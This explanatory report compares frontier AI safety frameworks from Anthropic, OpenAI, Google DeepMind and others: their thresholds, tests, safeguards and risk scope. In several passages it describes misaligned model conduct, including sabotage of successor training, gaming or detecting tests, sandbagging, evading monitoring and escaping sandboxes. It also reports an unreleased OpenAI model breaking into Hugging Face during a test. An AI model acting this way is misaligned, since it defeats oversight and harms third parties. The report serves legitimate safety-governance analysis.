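# Frontier AI safety frameworks: how they compare, why they focus on catastrophic risks, and where safety cases could fit

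## What is a frontier safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies title the document differently. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow much the same approach, in which the developer describes in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to some response if a model turns out to have them.

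*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frontier safety frameworks, defines them as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Companies mostly address smaller or more gradual harms elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, leaves them to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

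### One threat, from start to finish

Most frameworks address the threat that someone with a little scientific training could use an AI model to make and release a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the three most common threats. The biological weapons threat is a case of misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the model as a tool.

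The developer then works out what a model would have to be able to do for this to happen, and that level of ability becomes the capability threshold, which triggers stronger protection. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR quotes, works backwards from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm to find the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. For known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. That definition contains no number, so someone at the company has to decide what counts as "significantly".

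The developer runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. Some are exams with questions that biology experts help write, and testers compare the model's answers with those of human experts. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. Anthropic used uplift trials and a public set of biology questions to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR reports that Anthropic also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

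A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, more time to reason or many attempts at the same problem. It is easy to do badly. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it answer many times and keeping the best answer. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, although these techniques are among the first things that a determined attacker would try.

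Test results also become outdated, because a model can improve between rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a safety margin. In the same review, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not yet predict such improvement confidently with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

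If the model does reach the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards, many of which sit around the product. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exempts some trusted users from them. It also pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The plan it published in 2024 had several layers, so that one could catch what another missed. In one version, a small, cheap model would scan conversations after the fact and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.

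None of this helps if someone steals the model. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Frameworks therefore treat computer security as a safety measure, on a par with refusals and filters.

Safeguards can fail, so the developer must also judge the residual risk by asking what an attacker could still achieve with them in place. For the weapons threat, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry be able to make "a strong argument" that neither the product nor stolen weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. An argument of this kind, written out in full with its evidence, is a safety case. Anthropic expects to meet the standard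 itself but doesn't guarantee it, on the grounds that attackers keep adapting.

Then the company decides whether to go ahead, go ahead with conditions, or hold the model back. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. The 2026 editions leave more to judgement. Anthropic now publishes risk reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if competitors ignore them.

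Developers publish part of this reasoning in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and their results. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessment had become more subjective than the company would like.

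### Risks before release

Release is the dangerous moment for misuse by the public, as in the weapons example. But developers also use new models for their own work, before release or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Internal deployment matters most for the other main family of threats, misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, so it can cause harm even when every user means well.

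Anthropic worries that its staff might come to rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and deceive people. Such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to apply first inside the major AI companies, because a model used there might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

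The same steps from threat to decision apply to sabotage, but the testing is harder. Knowing what a model can do is mostly enough for the weapons threat, whereas for sabotage the developer also wants to know what the model tends to do when it has the opportunity. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

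So a developer has several points at which to stop and check a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments. When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. In OpenAI's framework, the safeguards required at each stage also depend on the model's danger level. According to the passages that METR quotes, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

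OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, placed a model called Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time the company had put any model at that level. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### What the frameworks have in common

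The frameworks differ in wording but overlap heavily in content. METR found nine recurring elements in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and nine set out when or how often the developer will run its tests. Eight have conditions for halting development, and seven cover full elicitation of a model's capabilities.

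A threshold is useful only if the tests can detect that a model has crossed it. This requires estimating the most a model can do, and a benchmark score shows only the least it can do if the test doesn't fully elicit its capabilities. METR also notes that xAI (the developer of the Grok models) and Magic (a company that builds coding models) rely more than most on benchmark scores, and neither is among the seven companies that state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

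METR counted only whether an element was present, which is an easy test to pass. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged the content and found commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. METR's counts are also dated, since its entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the policy and Anthropic has since rewritten the whole document.

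### How the frameworks came about

METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, publishing version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a living document on how it would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind came third on May 17, 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the first edition of its framework.

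That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. By METR's count, four more have joined since. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories as having no framework at about that time: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices.

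The latest available count is twelve published frameworks, but it is probably a little out of date. METR's comparison still had its December 2025 text in November 2026, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so the true number may be higher.

### The editions in force

Companies revise these documents often, so a claim about "Anthropic's policy" or "OpenAI's framework" means little without a date. Anthropic has issued nine editions since 2023. Five of them appeared between February 24 and July 8, 2026, starting with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, still listed version 3.4 as Anthropic's latest. The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth.

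On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI made the decision because Astra appeared to be approaching the Critical level and because, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. No rewritten edition had surfaced by early December 2026, so the latest known edition is still Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's September announcement about Astra linked to that version.

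In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document with a similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the titles below are those that METR listed in December 2025, and newer editions may exist.

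| Developer | Title | Edition in force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2 (rewrite announced August 2026; no new edition found) | April 15, 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Not confirmed | On METR's list, December 2025 |
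| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Not confirmed | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Not confirmed | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Not confirmed | On METR's list, December 2025 |

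## Which harms do the frameworks cover, and why are everyday harms left out?

Almost every framework covers chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, but developers disagree about what else belongs. METR listed the threats in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Six companies included automated AI research, in which a model does the work of AI researchers and could make progress too fast for people to check. Five included some form of loss of control, such as a model copying itself to other computers or escaping its developer's oversight. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA included manipulation, or using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

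| Developer | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Magic | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
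| Naver | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| G42 | Biological only | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | – | – | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
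| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Nuclear and radiological weapons, unlawful discrimination at scale |

These entries are out of date for at least two companies. Anthropic's 2026 policy also addresses sabotage by its own models, and OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 that covers loss of control and manipulation. Meta and G42 had the shortest lists, which covered only what people might do with a model, not what a model might do on its own.

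METR describes the Cohere and NVIDIA frameworks as emphasising risks specific to a domain, whereas the others concentrate on catastrophe. Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, is the only one of the twelve that doesn't list chemical or biological weapons. It instead lists illegal discrimination and other harms that a business customer might run into. NVIDIA covers the usual weapons and cyber threats and adds unlawful discrimination at scale. Its risk categories also depend on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts, so a tool that screens job applicants would presumably raise different concerns from one that writes code.

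### How developers choose

Since April 2025, OpenAI has used five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. Tracking means that it tests for a capability at each major release and prepares safeguards in advance. The risk has to be:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
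- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, the same people could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it once the event has happened.

A capability that falls short can still become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies to prepare for later. The 2025 edition has five: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (performing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

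OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list despite their severity, partly because a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. It also argued that much of the expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Even a severe threat can therefore drop off the tracked list because a company can't test for it properly.

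Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum published a joint industry rationale in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum's members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools make possible, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI's list is similar but also requires that the risk be measurable. A path can be credible even if the harm is unlikely, although the Forum warns developers against becoming too speculative.

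The Forum's best argument is that a fast, irreversible harm may come without adequate warning, so a developer has to prepare for it before anything has gone wrong, and may have to hold the model back. Developers can deal with many other harms by noticing them and fixing the product. The Forum also argues that governments generally acknowledge these extreme risks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. That argument is weaker, because governments also acknowledge some everyday harms. Discrimination in hiring, for example, is illegal in many countries.

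Whether a risk counts as net new depends on what the developer compares it with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in about 2021. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's policy at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Meta compared a model with everything already available, including other frontier models. Once a competitor has released a dangerous capability, it therefore stops counting as new under Meta's approach but still counts under OpenAI's. This difference is surprising because OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring its criteria.

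### How large is a catastrophe?

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no shared numerical definition of catastrophic risk. The thresholds that companies and governments have set differ widely.

| Who draws the line | People harmed | Economic damage | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
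| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to "many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes |
| US Federal Emergency Management Agency | Extraordinary mass casualties, with no number | Extraordinary damage or disruption, with no number | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law, as OpenAI restates it | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |

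The California figures come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its legal compliance document. OpenAI's own threshold is forty times higher than the legal one for deaths, if "thousands" means at least 2,000, and two hundred times higher for financial losses, if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a hospital network and cost $3 billion would be a catastrophe under the law but would fall well below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

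OpenAI keeps its own definition in the Preparedness Framework, where its practices may go further than the law requires. It uses the higher bar to decide which kinds of danger get its most intensive attention. Smaller attacks may still get attention, because a capability that could kill thousands of people could usually kill fifty as well.

The law's lower threshold does little for victims of everyday harms, because the law also requires that the damage come from a single incident. Fifty-one deaths linked to separate conversations over a year probably wouldn't count, though the same number in one attack would.

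### Five harms, five criteria

OpenAI has ruled on whole categories of risk but hasn't published a score for each criterion. In this table, only the rulings on weapons, persuasion and cyber capability are OpenAI's. The other entries are inferences from the wording of the criteria.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Does OpenAI track it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
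| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (OpenAI's ruling) |
| Influencing an election | Yes | Partly | No | Arguably | Arguably | No (OpenAI's ruling) |
| Worsening a user's mental health crisis | Only across many users | Partly | Only across many users | Arguably | Mostly no | No (inferred) |
| Biased hiring | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No (inferred) |
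| An agent breaking into a third party's systems | Yes | Yes | The ability, yes; one break-in, no | Yes | Yes, in the worst cases | The hacking ability, yes (OpenAI's ruling); one break-in, no (inferred) |

Help with weapons fits the criteria best. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of developing and using a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. The comparison with 2021 is also clear, since the concern is that a novice could now do what used to require an expert. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

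OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks, including election influence, don't meet its definition of severe harm. That is a fair reading, because a manipulated election might kill no one and cause no economic damage that anyone could total. OpenAI's other criteria rule out election influence less clearly. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and cheap, personalised persuasion might qualify. The result of a manipulated election is also hard to remedy, because countries rarely rerun elections.

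The chatbot that worsens a crisis is the hardest case. One person's death is irreversible, but it is far short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a chatbot with 100 million users gravely harmed one in 50,000 of them, however, that would be 2,000 people, which would meet the definition because it doesn't require a single event. This harm is probably excluded by the requirement that it be instantaneous or irremediable, since the developer can change the model after the first cases and so prevent most of the later ones. This reasoning depends on the developer noticing the early cases and acting on them. OpenAI mentions emotional well-being among the subjects it studies outside the framework, but it hasn't said which criterion such harm fails.

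Biased hiring is easier to measure than most of the risks that OpenAI tracks, because a tester can submit the same CV under different names and compare the results. It fails OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk mainly because employers discriminated long before 2021, and because an employer can correct the software and a court can award compensation. The total damage across an economy might be large, but people wouldn't normally call it mass death or sudden economic collapse, which the severity criterion seems meant to cover. OpenAI lists bias prevention as work it does outside the framework.

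An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI's framework covers its hacking ability. The framework's description of cyber risk also includes a model that gets past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. But OpenAI treats the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction as a Research Category, and one break-in would cause far less damage than its definition of severe harm requires.

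The Hugging Face break-in was a real case of this kind. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the incident had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. So an incident can be too small to count as severe and still be important evidence of what a model can do.

### Persuasion leaves and returns

Which harms a framework covers depends heavily on how the company defines them, as the example of persuasion shows. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a category, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contributions to such solutions, OpenAI cited its work on technical standards and its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

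Fortune (2025) reported that some safety and security experts praised the update for its clearer categories and stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) objected in detail to the removal of persuasion. He accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denied that this relieved OpenAI of its own responsibility. He thought including persuasion had been one of the first edition's strengths, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it, and he was unhappy that OpenAI hadn't even kept it as a Research Category. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could have kept measuring how persuasive its models were while supporting new laws, and its Research Categories exist for risks that don't yet meet all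 the criteria.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework, the edition in METR's comparison. The two companies made these decisions within six months of each other, with access to much the same research.

Legal requirements then led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. Its governance framework of May 2026, which has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Another OpenAI framework still leaves out election influence.

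The EU rules led OpenAI to put manipulation back on its list, but OpenAI treats it in less detail than cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For those harms, it sets out three tiers of danger and estimates how severe and how likely the harm is. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has no tiers for it, so there is not yet a threshold that a model could cross. OpenAI still believes that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand, which is close to its position when it removed persuasion.

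### Where everyday harms go instead

Companies handle everyday harms through other documents and teams. Usage policies, such as Anthropic's, list what customers may not do with a model. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cited the company's limits on political campaigning and lobbying and its investigations of misuse.

A behaviour specification sets out how the model itself should act. OpenAI updated its version, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new edition has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, support for human agency, and acting with care. Its top-level rules also put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of the law. A specification can address harms that no capability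 threshold would detect, such as a careless reply to someone in distress. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. This is a particular problem for everyday harms, because a conversation with a distressed user is often a difficult case.

Product and investigation teams deal with what happens after release. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed a report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI, a community safety report and new protections for teenagers. OpenAI does work on everyday harms, but it hasn't published the equivalent of a capability threshold for them, with a commitment to hold a model back until the safeguards are good enough.

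### Objections to the narrow focus

One objection is that the frameworks neglect people who are being harmed now, such as a rejected job applicant or a teenager in crisis, while much of the effort in them goes into disasters that haven't happened. The Frontier Model Forum replies that many developers already have broad risk policies, and that frameworks add further scrutiny for the most extreme dangers. It compares this to nuclear energy and finance, where companies also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. OpenAI similarly says that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

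This is a good defence of a separate document for catastrophes. A company that had to hold back every model with any measurable bias would probably release nothing or soon start ignoring its own thresholds. But the defence assumes that the policies for everyday harms are strong enough, and neither the Forum nor OpenAI shows that they are. Cohere and NVIDIA also include discrimination in their frameworks, which suggests that a framework can name an everyday harm without becoming unworkable. However, METR found no capability thresholds in either framework, so the two companies haven't shown that the stricter method would work for such harms.

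Another question is who should decide which harms matter most. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can't decide alone what balance of risks and benefits is acceptable, and calls for public discussion with a wide range of people. OpenAI says it draws on outside experts, industry bodies and governments when it assesses risks, but doesn't mention consulting the people most exposed to everyday harms, who might rank the risks differently.

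Another objection is that the frameworks miss slow or cumulative damage. Public trust could decline over many years without any single event meeting a threshold. The developers' reply follows from the Forum's argument that slow harms leave time to observe and correct them, while sudden ones may not. This is convincing for a biased hiring tool, which an employer can switch off, but much less so for slow harms that are hard to reverse, because the damage may be too widespread to undo by the time the evidence is clear.

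OpenAI's criteria leave some room for such harms, since a risk has to be instantaneous or irremediable but not necessarily both. The company already tracks one gradual process, AI self-improvement, whose Critical level involves a speed-up lasting several months. It included this risk because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and might be impossible to remedy. So slowness alone can't explain why OpenAI leaves out a gradual loss of trust. The severity criterion is the bigger obstacle, because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, which may not capture damage to a democracy.

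A related problem affects even the catastrophic risks that frameworks cover. If developers judge each model only by the risk it adds to what already exists, a series of small increases can add up to a large one, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if each of ten successive models raises the chance of a serious attack by 5 percent compared with the model before it, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up about 63 percent higher than at the start.

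A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with 2021, avoids this problem. The Forum worries that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful competitors carry on. It regards the question as open and suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry norm, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check them. That would discourage a company from letting its safety standards fall below its competitors', but it wouldn't prevent standards from slipping across the whole industry.

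## How do the developers' danger levels and required safeguards compare?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for many of the same dangers, but the same model could be above one company's threshold and below another's. Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguard it requires at each level. Anthropic describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. Google DeepMind recommends a level of computer security and judges the remaining risk case by case.

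### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two danger levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. The 2025 edition dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they had not affected OpenAI's decisions.

| Category | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process for a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
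| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
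| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research | Security controls |

Most of the safeguards at High concern release. OpenAI also wants protection when its own staff make heavy use of a model with High cyber ability, in case the model escapes the company's controls. The 2025 edition says OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards needed during development, but the edition doesn't specify them.

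OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, and sets in advance a score that would suggest, but not prove, that the model has reached a danger level. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and can ask for a deeper study, such as a trial in a biology laboratory.

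In its governance framework, OpenAI explains that the score isn't decisive because some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model has it. For example, a model that fails an exam on laboratory troubleshooting probably can't guide a novice through the work, but a model that passes might not be able to either. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

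Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the risk comes from malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. If the risk comes from a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model can't carry out long tasks by itself, that it follows instructions and human values even in new situations, that oversight would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do harm.

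*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 edition, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is mostly right. OpenAI does promise to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but it chooses them for each deployment, so outsiders can't know in advance how good a safeguard has to be.

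### The three tiers of OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, Tier 2 is worded much like High, and Tier 3 much like Critical. Tier 1 covers weaker abilities, such as summarising published research or answering general questions about hacking. There are small differences in wording. For example, Tier 2 for cyberattacks refers to substantial help for "small organizations", a phrase missing from the definition of High.

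The tiers for loss of control are more of an addition, because the Preparedness Framework has no single category for it. They combine a model's skill with its ability to deceive:

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
- Tier 2: the model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained work, and can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods.
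- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI doesn't list safeguards for each tier. It promises not to deploy a model if the residual risk is above an acceptable level, but it doesn't quantify that level. The governance framework also covers less of a model's life than the Preparedness Framework. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight.

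### Anthropic's thresholds and its two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's early policies used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, each level of capability originally had a matching set of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic has since loosened this link. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term only for groups of safeguards. Since February 2026 it has used ASLs only to describe protections it already has, such as the ASL-3 measures for its current models. It found a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid, so it now describes what a developer should be able to show.

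The current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic uses the short names CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
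| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that also holds for well-funded, well-staffed attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
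| Automated research in key fields | Research into unusually strong security, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, regular alignment assessments and better internal attempts to break its safeguards | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic made this split because it sees a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused loses some of its ability to do safety research. The problem is real, but the split means that Anthropic's promises are weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but makes no such prediction for new weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, but says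 it can't guarantee any level of safety alone.

The industry recommendation for automated research is also very demanding. A developer would have to show that even employees with the most access couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this would probably require controls that apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

Anthropic doesn't specify a test score for any threshold. It dropped prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and asked instead for a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds. The 2026 policy says that Anthropic can't yet give much advance detail on which tests will be decisive. Anthropic admits that this has a drawback, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

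None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so the policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's High or Critical cyber level. Anthropic can still discuss threats outside these thresholds in its risk reports.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 edition has five. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one covers cyberattacks, one covers harmful manipulation, and two cover AI research. The same edition introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for a model's ability to act stealthily.

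Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests later versions if they have changed enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical level. A model that reaches this threshold might reach the Critical level before the next full round of tests, so the company starts working out a response early.

Google DeepMind also draws on its own experience to judge the two levels for AI research. An outsider might put far more effort than the testers did into extracting a model's abilities in weapons or hacking. But Google DeepMind doesn't expect any outsider to put significantly more effort than it does into speeding up AI research, so its own rate of progress is useful evidence.

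When a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, tests them and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. At a Critical level, it also requires a safety case. To judge the residual risk, it considers how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It also reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker protection.

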